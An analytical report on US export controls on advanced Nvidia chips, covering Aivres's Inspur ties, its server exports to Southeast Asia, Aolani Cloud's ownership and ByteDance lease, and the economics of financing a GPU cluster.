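The percentage attracted attention because of the affiliates rule, which BIS published on 30 September 2025. Until then, the Entity List did not automatically cover a listed company's subsidiaries, so BIS had to name each one, as it did with the six Inspur companies. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies own 50% or more, directly or indirectly. It does the same for companies on the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of organizations with military ties.

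Asia Times points out that Inspur Group's indirect share is 33%, which is below the threshold. That calculation counts only the shares of Inspur Group, which BIS listed in 2023. If Inspur Electronic is one of the six subsidiaries listed in 2025, a firm that it wholly owns would be 100% owned by a listed company, however small the group's own share. The names of those six subsidiaries therefore need to be checked before the 33% figure is used as proof that Aivres is outside the rule.

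Even a 100% share would probably not bring Aivres itself under the rule, because the rule covers foreign companies and Aivres is American. The percentage could matter for any foreign subsidiaries Aivres has. For a Malaysian subsidiary, for instance, BIS would have to trace ownership through Aivres in California to China.

The affiliates rule has applied for only about six weeks. BIS suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025. On 9 November 2026, the day the suspension was due to end, BIS extended it through 10 January 2027. China likewise extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, and its commerce ministry linked the decision to the latest round of trade talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The timing suggests that the rule's future depends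 at least as much on those talks as on any judgment about companies like Aivres.

As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended. It will apply again in January unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extends the suspension or changes the rule. BIS could change it, because it has not yet considered the public comments and intends to do so in future rulemaking.

### Why a sale from Nvidia to Aivres is not an export

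Nvidia needs a license to send a Blackwell chip to China, but not to sell the same chip to a Chinese-owned company in California. This is because export control law lets the government regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport takes an American product from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer gives the product a new user or a new use within one foreign country.

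None of these things happens when Nvidia delivers chips to Aivres in California. The chips stay in the United States, and the buyer is an American corporation, which the law treats as separate from its shareholders even if all of them are Chinese.

RiCloud AI, the other company in the CBS investigation, follows the same arrangement. It is a data center firm in San Jose owned by Shenzhen-based Yuxing InfoTech. According to Faisal, public filings class Nvidia's sales to RiCloud as domestic American sales. RiCloud became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its incorporation, and later reached the Preferred level. This year it signed a $120 million agreement to lease 300 B300 servers to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The lease may be legitimate, but the customer's history is a good reason to ask who will use the servers.

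Even in a domestic sale, a seller may not supply goods that it knows will be exported in violation of the rules. US law also forbids companies anywhere to buy restricted American technology on behalf of a blacklisted firm, according to Eastern Mirror. Aivres may therefore buy chips for its own business but not as Inspur's purchasing agent.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Aivres buys on Inspur's behalf. Shared history, staff and offices do not prove that it does. Better evidence would be instructions from Inspur to place a particular order, payments from Inspur for the chips, or deliveries to Inspur. Investigators with access to bank records and internal messages could look for all of these, while journalists mostly have to infer them.

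The main export controls apply when Aivres sends a finished rack abroad. Whether the shipment needs a license depends on the product, the destination, and who receives and uses it, not on who owns the exporter. Aivres's ownership would matter more if Nvidia delivered chips to it outside the United States, because the headquarters rule requires a license for advanced chips going to a company whose ultimate parent is in China.

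Aivres, a server maker in California, could therefore legally receive chips from Nvidia even with a Chinese parent, while Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could buy them only if it had no Chinese parent.

### What Aivres shipped to Southeast Asia

The New York Times found that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology from the United States to Southeast Asia from April 2024 to February 2026, including more than $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips. The totals come from trade records that the newspaper analyzed with ImportGenius, a company that collects shipping data. Its reporters also read corporate documents and supply contracts, visited sites on both sides of the Pacific, and spoke to more than twelve people from government, the technology industry and research firms.

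Shipping records are good evidence for the total because they show who sent the goods, who received them and what value the exporter declared. Such databases have gaps, so "at least" is the right qualification. Customs forms do not list a cloud company's customers, so the reporters needed the contracts and interviews to identify the final user.

According to 自由財經, the equipment went to data centers and technology companies in Southeast Asia, some of which provide cloud computing to ByteDance, Alibaba and other large Chinese firms. This strongly supports the claim that ByteDance and Alibaba are among the final users, but it doesn't show how much of the $5.6 billion served either company, because the data centers may have other customers.

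Megaspeed, which bought most of its Nvidia hardware from Aivres, probably accounts for a large part of the total. Internal records list an $804 million order from its Malaysian subsidiary in July 2025 for 249 GB300 modules, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Reuters reviewed the records but could not establish which of the transactions went through.

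The Malaysian order would be very large for Aivres to deliver, but not out of proportion to what it had already shipped. Its exports to the region averaged about $240 million a month, so the reported hardware cost of $2.5 billion equals around ten months of exports.

The newspaper's total probably includes few of the reported 36,000 chips, because it only runs through February 2026 and the Journal was still describing the cluster as a plan in March. Finding Aolani's racks would require trade records from later months.

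#### Whether the servers went on to China

Several retellings make stronger claims than the detailed accounts of the investigation. Eastern Mirror first describes the whole $5.6 billion as technology supplied "from the US to China" and later writes that the goods went to Southeast Asia first, "from where they were diverted to China". If that were right, the investigation would have uncovered one of the largest smuggling operations since the controls began.

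自由財經 describes two separate trails. The first, which accounts for the $5.6 billion, leads from Aivres to data centers and technology companies in Southeast Asia, where Chinese firms use the machines as cloud customers. Asia Times likewise writes that the servers "ultimately served Chinese customers", which is true of a machine in Malaysia if its user is in Shanghai. The newspaper's own summary line, which the news aggregator AInauten reproduces under the headline *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America’s Best A.I. Chips*, describes Inspur's subsidiary as shipping chips "to feed China's leading A. I. firms". This wording also does not specify where the chips are.

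The second trail does lead into China, where a company called Maginfra imported more than $700 million worth of servers from Malaysia in six months. The prices of over 1,500 of them matched those of high-end AI equipment. Maginfra has no direct formal connection to Inspur, but it has a state-owned background, its address is close to Inspur's headquarters, and several inventors named on its patents used to work for Inspur. The reporters also found that Chinese universities, including some involved in defense research, had sought or obtained servers built by Maginfra and Inspur that contained advanced chips. In November 2025, Maginfra signed a $165 million contract to sell high-performance computing technology to a division of a Chinese state-owned bank.

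William George, director of research at ImportGenius, found it hard not to see all this as a Chinese state-backed network for getting around export controls. His firm supplied the trade data and knows it well, but some of the evidence is indirect. A shipment's price can suggest the kind of server but can't identify its chips, and former colleagues can work for two companies that do no business with each other.

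To show that Aivres's exports reached China, someone would have to match servers that Maginfra imported with servers that Aivres had sent to Malaysia, for example by serial number. 自由財經 reports no such match. A connection is plausible because both trails pass through Malaysia. But even if Aivres had built every server that Maginfra imported, they would account for only $700 million, an eighth of the $5.6 billion, so the claim that the whole amount went to China would still be wrong.

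For the ByteDance cluster, it matters whether servers are sent to China or rented out in Malaysia. Sending restricted servers from Malaysia to China without a license is diversion and breaks US law, while Nvidia publicly defended renting out the same servers in Malaysia. The finding that Aivres supplied data centers whose customers include Chinese companies is better supported than the conclusion that it had already been caught smuggling.

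#### The replies and the federal inquiry

Aivres, Inspur, Maginfra, Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the New York Times. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told the newspaper that the company does not support the diversion of its products, sells to well-known partners, and works with them to make sure all sales comply with US export controls.

Rizzo's answer is similar to what Nvidia says about its cloud partners. The answer, as given in published summaries, does not address who owns Aivres, whether Nvidia knew about the connection to Inspur, or what Nvidia checks when Aivres exports a rack. The connection would have been hard to miss, because the same American business used the Inspur name until 2023. Nvidia most likely knew about it and considered the sales legal.

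Four officials told the newspaper, on condition of anonymity, that federal officials had started to look into Aivres's business. It was unclear how far the inquiry had got, and no public document confirms it, unlike the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. In late November the US government was not accusing Aivres or RiCloud of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026).

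The inquiry is a risk for prospective Aivres customers even if Aivres has broken no law. If BIS stopped Aivres from exporting, a customer could lose racks it had partly paid for, along with spare parts and repairs for those already installed. The Eastmoney columnist expected sanctions to disrupt shipments for ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. Inspur Electronic's shares fell 3.8% on the first trading day after the New York Times published its investigation.

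### The Indonesian deal with INF Tech

An earlier sale by Aivres was similar to the Malaysian plan but much smaller. The Wall Street Journal described it in November 2025, in an article that the law firm Mayer Brown posted as *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025). The deal had four steps:

1. Nvidia sold Blackwell chips to Aivres in the United States.
2. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecom company, for about $100 million.
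3. Indosat operated the racks in Jakarta.
4. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health care, rented the computing power.

At 72 chips per rack, the deal involved 2,304 GPUs, which press reports round to 2,300. The price works out to about $3.1 million per rack.

Some reports again place the hardware in China. PC Gamer writes that the chips "made their way to China via an Indonesian company", and Asia Times says that servers built by Aivres "were diverted into China" after reaching Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware, working from the same Journal investigation, writes that INF Tech gained access to GPUs operated by a company in Jakarta. Its version is the most convincing, because INF Tech would have had little reason to rent computing power from Indosat if the racks had been in Shanghai.

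Lawyers considered the deal legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company, which exported them to an Indonesian company. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and it neither bought nor received the chips. Critics mainly worried that a blacklisted company could use the same route. A server maker cannot directly see who logs in to its servers after delivery, so the cloud operator would have to identify and refuse such a customer.

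According to the Journal's sources, Indosat bought the racks after it had secured its customer in Shanghai, so the export served existing Chinese demand rather than a general-purpose cloud that later attracted a Chinese tenant. In a deal of this kind, the server maker may well learn who the user will be, since the buyer needs the racks to suit that user and arrive on the right date.

The Malaysian plan has the same structure, with Aolani in Indosat's place and ByteDance in INF Tech's, but it is nearly 16 times as large. The Indonesian deal shows that Aivres had sold the same type of rack to a foreign operator that already had a Chinese customer. It is less useful as a guide to Aolani's finances, because Indosat had an established telecom business to support it if INF Tech stopped paying, while Aolani is a young neocloud.

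## Aolani Cloud: owners, customers and growth

Aolani is private, so it is harder to assess than Indosat, a listed company with published accounts. Outsiders know about Aolani mainly from its press releases and from what the Wall Street Journal found in company registry documents. The releases cover its growth in some detail but do not name its shareholders.

### Founders and management

According to The Decoder, a group of investors set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. The Decoder names only one of them, K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture capital firm. Aolani is headquartered in Singapore, and its chief executive is Nicholas Chia. Its 2026 releases do not name a chair or any other director.

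Aolani says it has been an Nvidia Cloud Partner since 2023. If so, Nvidia admitted it within months of its founding and more than a year before its first reported lease to ByteDance. Nvidia approved Megaspeed the same year, also before it had revenue. Nvidia probably judged Aolani mainly on the people and money behind it, because there would have been little else to examine in such a new company.

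### K3's ties to ByteDance

K3 has also invested in ByteDance, Aolani's best-known customer. TVS Motor's *Kuok Meng Xiong*, a biography of K3's founder on the Indian motorcycle maker's website, lists ByteDance among K3's 70 portfolio companies and describes Kuok as a director of ByteDance (Singapore). A second biography, DealStreetAsia's *Kuok Meng Xiong*, lists him as a board member of "ByteDance SEA", presumably the company's Southeast Asian business.

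Neither biography has a date. The TVS Motor text refers to K3's investments over "the last 8 years", and DealStreetAsia says Kuok has been investing since 2012, so the TVS Motor text may date from around 2020. Kuok could therefore have left the ByteDance board before Aolani existed. But *SynapX secured hundreds of millions in investment* (Zhang, 2026) still listed ByteDance in K3's portfolio in April 2026, along with the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Moonshot and the American company OpenAI.

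This connection may help explain how a company with no track record won ByteDance as a customer. It also gives K3 an interest in both sides of the contract, so a lender should check whether the rent is at market price. The connection doesn't show that ByteDance controls Aolani, because K3 owns shares in ByteDance, not the other way round. A venture capital firm's stake in a company of ByteDance's size is also usually small.

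US officials have objected to a similar connection before. According to The Decoder, in 2024 they forced G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance. G42 would otherwise have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The parallel is loose because G42 held the shares itself, while in Aolani's case an investor holds them.

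### What the Cayman structure leaves unknown

Many Asian startups have a Cayman holding company, because the territory does not tax company profits and international investors are used to its company law. The structure is therefore not a warning sign in itself. But the Cayman Islands do not publish companies' shareholders, and the press accounts of the Journal's findings leave several gaps:

- how much of Aolani K3 owns, and whether Kuok or anyone else from K3 sits on its board
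- who the other founding investors are and where they are based
- who can appoint and dismiss the directors, which may not follow from the size of each stake if some shares carry extra votes
- whether anyone, ByteDance included, holds an option or a loan that could turn into shares

The answers matter because the headquarters rule would apply to Aolani if its ultimate parent were based in China. The holding company's place of incorporation doesn't show where the parent is based. ByteDance's top company is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but its headquarters are in Beijing. Nvidia's compliance team presumably concluded that Aolani had no Chinese parent, but it reached the same conclusion about Megaspeed.

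An outsider could start with Singapore's company registry, which sells profiles listing local companies' directors and shareholders. Aolani's profile may list only the Cayman company as its owner. Annual accounts, which a Singapore company owned by another company generally has to file, could reveal more, because accounting standards require them to identify the company's parent and whoever ultimately controls it. The accounts would not necessarily disclose a private agreement between the shareholders, so a lender or supplier should ask directly for any such agreement and the Cayman shareholder register.

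### Who rents from Aolani

ByteDance and FriendliAI are the only customers that the press or Aolani has named. ByteDance began leasing H100s from Aolani in February 2025. The size of the lease is not public, but it cannot have been very large, because all of Aolani's operating hardware was worth only about $100 million in March 2026.

On 10 September 2026, Aolani announced the partnership with FriendliAI, whose customers include the South Korean group LG. The announcement does not give the number of GPUs, their location or the length of the contract. It does support Aolani's statement to Tanna and Christy in March that it aimed to serve several companies. However, FriendliAI is a startup and is unlikely to need nearly as much capacity as ByteDance reportedly wanted.

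Aolani does not mention ByteDance in its releases about FriendliAI, Nvidia or the Philippines. Cloud companies often promise their customers confidentiality, and Aolani has an obvious reason not to advertise ByteDance as a customer. Its published customer list could therefore understate how much of its business comes from Chinese companies.

Aolani's choice of software is a small sign that it wants a mix of customers. AAP's *Aolani and Rafay Collaborate on One of the Industry's First NVIDIA DSX* (2026) describes a platform that lets a cloud company divide its machines among many tenants, who can set up their own computing environments. A company that rented every rack to ByteDance would have less use for these features, although the platform can also help manage a single-tenant cluster. The view that Aolani exists mainly to serve ByteDance fits what is public about its business in 2025, but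 is less certain for late 2026.

### What the contract would have to show

Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. This is plausible, because ByteDance needs computing power and would gain only legal trouble from owning the racks. But the contract is not public, and a reviewer would need to check several of its terms.

Legal ownership of the racks should stay with Aolani or with a lender or leasing company that finances them. Aolani's wording about "claims" goes further than ownership. For example, if ByteDance had paid in advance and could seize racks when Aolani failed to deliver the service, it would have a claim over the chips without owning them. A right to a refund would be a claim only against Aolani. Tom's Hardware wrote that initial payments had reportedly been made, but did not say who had paid.

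The contract should also leave Aolani in control of the machines, with the highest administrator rights and the power to decide who can enter the data hall and to cut off a user. It also helps if the contract lets Aolani move ByteDance to other machines, because ByteDance is then buying an amount of computing power rather than the use of particular racks. International accounting standards treat a contract as a lease if the customer receives nearly all the benefit of specific machines and directs their use. The customer then has to record an asset in its accounts even though the supplier owns the hardware. Such an entry in ByteDance's accounts would not contradict Aolani, but it would make the arrangement look less like an ordinary cloud service.

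The length of the contract and the rules for ending it show who carries the financial risk. GPUs lose value quickly, so a customer that signs for five years with no right to leave early may pay for most of their useful life, which is economically close to buying them on credit. Aolani should be able to suspend the service immediately if the law changes or BIS puts the customer on the Entity List, and the customer should not be able to take hardware as compensation.

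A purchase option would conflict most directly with Aolani's statement. If ByteDance could buy the racks at the end of the contract, especially for a token price, it would have a claim on them from the start. Exercising the option in Malaysia would also be an in-country transfer to a company based in China, which requires a license for chips of this kind. An option to buy Aolani's shares would need the same scrutiny because it could make ByteDance Aolani's parent company.

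### Operating, committed and intended capacity

Aolani's announcements mix machines it already has, machines it has agreed to install, and data center space it hopes to fill. The table separates them.

| Date | Announcement | What kind of capacity it is |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | RM10.8 billion for data centers and cloud infrastructure in Malaysia | A spending commitment with no published number of GPUs |
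| 27 July 2026 | Rafay's software on GB200 NVL72 racks | Installed or being installed; number and site not public |
| 10 September 2026 | GPU cloud services for FriendliAI | A customer agreement; volume not public |
| 21 September 2026 | 22,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in Malaysia and the Philippines | Committed, due in early 2027 |
| 28 September 2026 | More than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in the Philippines | Committed, due in the first quarter of 2027; presumably part of the 22,000 |
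| 1 October 2026 | A trial of Karman's power management system | No new GPUs |
| 19 October 2026 | 500 megawatts (MW) of data center capacity in Malaysia | Intended, from the second half of 2027 |

The first item, worth RM10.8 billion, is the most interesting for the ByteDance plan. Malaysia's digital economy agency, MDEC, announced the commitment when it gave Aolani Malaysia Digital status, which can bring tax breaks and other benefits. The commitment was worth roughly $2.5 billion, almost exactly the hardware cost that the Journal reported five months later. It was also more than two thirds of the total in Newswav's *Malaysia secures RM15 billion in approved digital investments from Singapore-based tech companies*. The commitment is good evidence that Aolani was already planning an expansion of the reported size in 2025. It doesn't show who the customer was, and it also covered data centers,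 while the Journal's figure was for hardware alone.

#### The agreement with Nvidia

The September agreement is the firmest of the plans for 2027, because Aolani and Nvidia signed it and it specifies a number of GPUs and a date. Aolani calls it the first of its scale for a company founded in Southeast Asia. The agreement includes revenue sharing and credit support. Nvidia will presumably receive part of the rental income and back some of Aolani's obligations, which would make it easier for Aolani to borrow.

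Aolani says the agreement "will unlock financing", so some of the money may not have been in place when the two companies signed. If Nvidia shares the revenue, it has a continuing financial interest in a customer that its staff are supposed to vet.

In the Philippines, Aolani will finance, install and operate the GPUs while its local partner provides the site, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *YCO Cloud and Aolani partner to deliver one of the first NVIDIA* (2026). The intended users include local government bodies, Philippine companies and startups, and foreign AI companies. This part of the expansion is therefore less likely to house ByteDance's cluster, though ByteDance could still be a tenant.

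#### Power capacity

Some of the announcements are easy to misread as additional capacity. LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani, Karman partner to unlock 50% more AI compute capacity* (2026) describes a proof of concept on Blackwell hardware, so the 50% is a goal for Aolani rather than a result. Karman's system measures how much electricity each rack uses and reallocates unused power, so that a data center can run more GPUs on the same supply. Its first commercial deployment, in North America, achieved a gain of 33%.

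The 500 MW is even less certain, because Aolani has signed letters of intent for it, and such letters usually allow either side to withdraw. Xinhua reports that this capacity, together with the roughly 80 MW committed in 2026, would bring Aolani's planned total in Malaysia to as much as 580 MW.

Aolani expects to have more than 100 MW for over 48,000 GPUs, or about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 80 MW would support about 38,000 GPUs and another 500 MW about 240,000. The 38,000 figure matches the upper limit for Malaysia implied by Aolani's GPU counts. All these numbers come from Aolani, so the match shows that its plans are consistent but doesn't confirm that the machines are running.

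### Whether the other 26,000 GPUs are ByteDance's

About 26,000 of the GPUs in Aolani's September total are outside the Nvidia agreement. The 22,000 it covers are Blackwell Ultra chips, but the March plan was for B200s. Unless ByteDance switched to the newer Blackwell Ultra, its chips would have to be among the 26,000.

At least 23,000 of the 26,000 GPUs Aolani was counting on in September could not have been in operation in March. The Journal's figures imply a price of about $70,000 per GPU, including the rest of the rack, so $100 million would have bought around 1,400. Even if the older H100 servers cost half as much per GPU, Aolani would have been operating fewer than 3,000.

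This makes it more likely that much of the reported plan went ahead, since a young company is unlikely to buy so much hardware without a big customer, and ByteDance is the only one of that size publicly linked to Aolani. But an unnamed customer could have taken the capacity, and Aolani has not said how many of the 26,000 were already installed. The shortfall against the 36,000 in the Journal's report does not disprove the plan either, because ByteDance could have found some of the capacity elsewhere.

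Aolani made all of these announcements before the BIS rule of 19 November 2026 required licenses to send advanced chips to Malaysia. Its targets for 2027 do not take the rule into account, because its October statement came out on the 19th, a month before the rule. If licenses are slow or BIS refuses them, Aolani will probably give up the 500 MW first, because letters of intent are easier to abandon than a signed agreement with Nvidia.

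## What the cluster costs and how a small firm can finance it

Aolani's existing machines are worth about $100 million, and renting them out could not pay for a project of more than $2.5 billion, so most of the money had to come from someone else. Tom's Hardware wrote in March that it was "not completely clear who is funding it", and no company in the chain has explained the funding since. The amount the cluster would have to earn can still be estimated, which shows what a lender would want to see before paying for it.

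### The price of a rack

The reported figures imply these prices:

$2.5 billion ÷ 500 racks = $5 million per rack

$2.5 billion ÷ 36,000 chips ≈ $69,000 per chip

Nvidia does not publish a list price for the GB200 NVL72, so the best comparison is with other deals whose size and value are known.

| Deal | Reported amount | Per rack | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aolani's planned cluster | Over $2.5 billion for 500 GB200 racks | $5.0 million | $69,000 |
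| GMI Cloud's "AI factory" in Taiwan | $500 million for 96 GB300 racks | $5.2 million | $71,000 |
| Megaspeed's order of July 2025 | $804 million for 249 GB300 "modules" | $3.2 million, if a module is a rack | $45,000 |
| Indosat's purchase from Aivres | About $100 million for 32 GB200 racks | $3.1 million | $43,000 |

The lower prices are probably for the racks alone. The GMI Cloud figure is for a whole project, and Aolani's is close enough to it that it probably covers more than racks too. A cluster of this size also needs switches and cables to connect the racks, storage for training data, ordinary servers to manage the work, and spare parts.

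The $2.5 billion figure probably leaves out the building and its power supply, as well as electricity, staff and interest. Tanna and Christy wrote of a "hardware build-out", and The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) also applies the figure to the hardware.

At Indosat's price, 500 racks would cost about $1.6 billion, leaving more than $900 million for everything else, which is a lot for networking and storage. Prices may have risen since the Indonesian deal, or the Journal's sources may have estimated too high.

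### What the chips must earn

Suppose that the hardware costs $2.5 billion, is worth nothing after five years, and has paying users 80% of the time. The calculation is then:

36,000 chips × 8,760 hours a year × 80% ≈ 252 million chip-hours a year

$500 million a year ÷ 252 million chip-hours ≈ $1.98 per chip-hour

Interest adds to this. Lenders usually set the rate on such loans as a margin over the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the standard benchmark for dollar loans. Based on the loans described below, 8% is a reasonable assumption for a borrower like Aolani. If Aolani borrowed the full $2.5 billion at that rate and repaid it in five equal yearly installments, it would owe $626 million a year. Interest would average about $126 million of that, or 50 cents per chip-hour.

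Aolani's own capacity figures imply about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, including cooling. At an assumed 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, running the machines at full power around the clock would cost about $66 million a year in electricity. That adds 26 cents per chip-hour, bringing the total to about $2.74. Data center rent, staff and repairs would be extra, and every $25 million a year spent on these would add about 10 cents per chip-hour.

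The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful and how much of the time someone pays to use them. In the next table, the other assumptions stay the same and Aolani repays the loan over the life of the chips.

| Useful life | Paid for 60% of the time | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $5.48 | $4.11 | $3.29 |
| 4 years | $4.34 | $3.25 | $2.60 |
| 5 years | $3.66 | $2.74 | $2.20 |
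| 6 years | $3.21 | $2.41 | $1.92 |

The last column fits the reported deal best because a customer that leases a whole cluster usually pays for every hour, whether or not it uses the chips. A neocloud that rents to many small customers will have some machines sitting idle, so it needs to charge a higher price.

#### Comparison with 2026 rents

The most useful recent price comes from Tencent, another large Chinese technology company. *Tencent leases 100,000 Oracle AI chips abroad in a $7bn deal* (Dina, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Tencent signed a five-year lease for chips in the American company Oracle's data centers in Southeast Asia. At $7 billion for 100,000 chips, Tencent would pay $1.60 per chip for every hour of the five years.

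At that price, 36,000 chips would bring in about $504 million a year, or $2.5 billion over five years. That would repay the hardware but leave nothing for interest or electricity. For the rent to cover those too, ByteDance would have to pay about $690 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years.

Several things could explain the gap. Oracle may be renting out older or cheaper chips, since the report doesn't name the model. Tencent is also paying a large part of the rent in advance, which saves Oracle interest. Aolani's hardware may cost less than reported. At Indosat's price per rack, the cost of chips, interest and electricity falls to about $1.45 an hour, excluding the network. Or Aolani may be counting on the chips to still earn money in their sixth year.

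ByteDance's lease from Nscale in Norway offers a rougher check. It brought Nscale about $24 million in 2025 for the use of 2,304 B200 chips. That is $1.19 per chip-hour if ByteDance had the chips all year and $2.38 if it had them for half the year. The price could have been close to Tencent's, but the lease dates are too uncertain to pin it down.

A five-year lease at around $2.20 an hour to one reliable customer could pay for the cluster, but the margin for error is small. If ByteDance left after three years and no one replaced it, Aolani would still owe two installments of $626 million each.

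### Ways to pay for the chips

Lenders rarely cover the whole price of a cluster, so a neocloud also needs money from shareholders, who lose their investment first if the business fails. Nscale, for example, raised $1.1 billion by selling shares and another $433 million in a later round before it announced a large GPU loan in February 2026. No comparable sum is public for Aolani. The rest of the money can come from the customer, lenders, suppliers or the chipmaker.

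| Method | Who loses if the customer leaves | Trace in public records | Evidence for Aolani |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer prepayment | The customer, unless it can get the money back | An advance payment in both companies' accounts | Someone reportedly made initial payments; payer unknown |
| Loan secured on the chips | The lenders, if the chips sell for less than the debt | A registered charge that names the lender | None public |
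| Loan secured on the lease | The lenders, if they cannot collect the remaining rent | A charge over the contract or the account that receives the rent | None public |
| Supplier credit | The server maker or Nvidia | Unpaid invoices in the supplier's accounts, usually without the buyer's name | None public |
| Revenue sharing with credit support | The chipmaker, up to the limit of its guarantee | A total for all guarantees in the chipmaker's accounts | Announced with Nvidia in September 2026, for other GPUs |

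A charge is a lender's right to take particular assets if the borrower does not pay. Companies in Singapore and Malaysia generally have to register charges, and anyone can search for them for a small fee. This is probably the cheapest way for an outsider to find out who financed Aolani's racks. The search has to include subsidiaries, because borrowers often hold the chips in a separate company.

#### Customer prepayment

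Tencent is paying about 30% of its Oracle lease upfront, or around $2.1 billion. The same share of a $3.5 billion contract would give Aolani a little over $1 billion, about two fifths of the hardware cost, before it had installed any racks.

Prepayment by a customer is the simplest source of money for a small cloud company, since a customer that needs the chips has its own reason to pay early. The customer takes the risk that the racks arrive late or that the cloud company goes bankrupt.

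A customer's accounts can show prepayments. Tencent's cash flow was negative by $2.06 billion in the second quarter of 2026, reportedly for the first time in more than a decade, and its chief financial officer blamed spending on AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing power. ByteDance is private and does not publish such accounts, so a payment to Aolani would be easier to find in the accounts of Aolani's Singapore company, as a debt to customers.

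The initial payments that Tom's Hardware mentioned could equally have been ByteDance's payments to Aolani or Aolani's deposit to Aivres. If they were a deposit, Aolani had some money by March, but the source of that money would still be unclear.

#### Loans secured on the chips or the lease

In a typical GPU loan, the borrower pledges both the chips and the customer's contract. Payments under the contract repay the loan, and if the customer stops paying, the lender can sell the chips or rent them out again.

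In February 2026, for example, Nscale announced a $1.4 billion loan secured on GPUs, from lenders led by funds that PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx manage (Nscale, 2026). City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* explains that Nscale draws the money as it deploys hardware, and that the GPUs serve contracts that customers have already signed.

The interest rate depends largely on who that customer is. CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, or about 5.9% at a fixed rate, on an $8.5 billion loan backed by a contract with a large AI company, according to Converge Digest. Lambda, another American neocloud, pays 3 points over SOFR on a loan for chips that serve a single customer with an investment-grade credit rating, which signals a low risk of default, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade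 Rating*. The margin was 4.5 points on another CoreWeave loan, tied to customers without such a rating, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*.

CoreWeave's fixed rate implies that lenders expected SOFR to average a little under 4%, so adding a margin of 4.5 points gives the 8% assumed above. The rate could be much higher in a bad market. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net*, notes that yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15% in October 2026. At 15%, interest on Aolani's cluster would cost about 97 cents per chip-hour instead of 50.

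Chinese customers make these loans harder to arrange. 9fin, a news service on debt markets, describes bankers struggling with a planned loan of $3 billion to $4 billion for an Indonesian data center. The GPUs would secure the loan, but some of the users are Chinese companies that are not legally allowed to own them. If the cloud company failed, a customer that depends on the machines would normally be an obvious buyer. Here the lenders would have to find another buyer and check the export rules before selling.

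Some lenders stay away. Octus, which covers debt markets, reports that US sensitivity about technology reaching China has caused problems for data center lending in Asia. The Japanese bank Nomura was struggling to find other investors to take on a $120 million loan to Firmus, a Singapore data center company. That loan was about a twentieth of the cost of Aolani's project.

Even so, banks have lent a comparable amount to a younger company. Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud that launched in August 2026, obtained a loan of up to $3.1 billion the following month. Citi, ING, Natixis, Qatar National Bank and United Overseas Bank arranged the loan, according to Mayer Brown (2026), which advised the lenders. The Next Web's *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia* attributes the banks' confidence partly to one of Zankore's backers, Indosat, which has land, power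 connections and an established business.

Zankore shows that a borrower's age and existing hardware matter less than who supports it. Zankore is a less encouraging example for Aolani because Aolani's only publicly named shareholder is a venture capital firm.

#### Supplier credit

Aivres could also have delivered the racks and let Aolani pay later. Server makers often give buyers a few weeks or months to pay, but several years of credit would be unusual at this scale, because Aivres itself has to pay Nvidia for the chips.

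Long-term credit from Aivres would also complicate Aolani's account of the deal. If Aivres kept a claim on the racks until Aolani had paid for them, a Chinese-owned company could have the right to repossess them in Malaysia, even though ByteDance had no claim. Anyone reviewing the purchase contract should check when ownership passes to Aolani.

#### Support from Nvidia

Nvidia can help a neocloud borrow without lending it money. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company's role to a central bank's. According to Parekh's summary of the report, Nvidia had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers by July 2026. These include agreements to pay some landlords if their tenants default and to buy computing capacity. Nvidia had also invested, or agreed to invest, more than $7 billion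 directly in AI cloud companies, which helps them pay the part of the price that lenders won't cover.

Zankore's financing includes revenue sharing and credit support, as does Aolani's September agreement with Nvidia. Nvidia sells more chips this way, but if customers leave, Nvidia may have to pay part of the debt on chips it has already sold.

Aolani's agreement makes it more plausible that the company could borrow billions, but does not show how it paid for the machines meant for ByteDance. The RM10.8 billion commitment of October 2025 does not show this either, since it records how much Aolani intended to spend but not who would provide the money.

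### Nscale and its largest customer

Nscale is the best available comparison because it rented Blackwell chips to ByteDance and then had to publish its finances before selling shares in the United States. It also used the same server maker. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Financial Times identified Aivres and Kaytus, another Inspur subsidiary, as suppliers to the Norwegian site.

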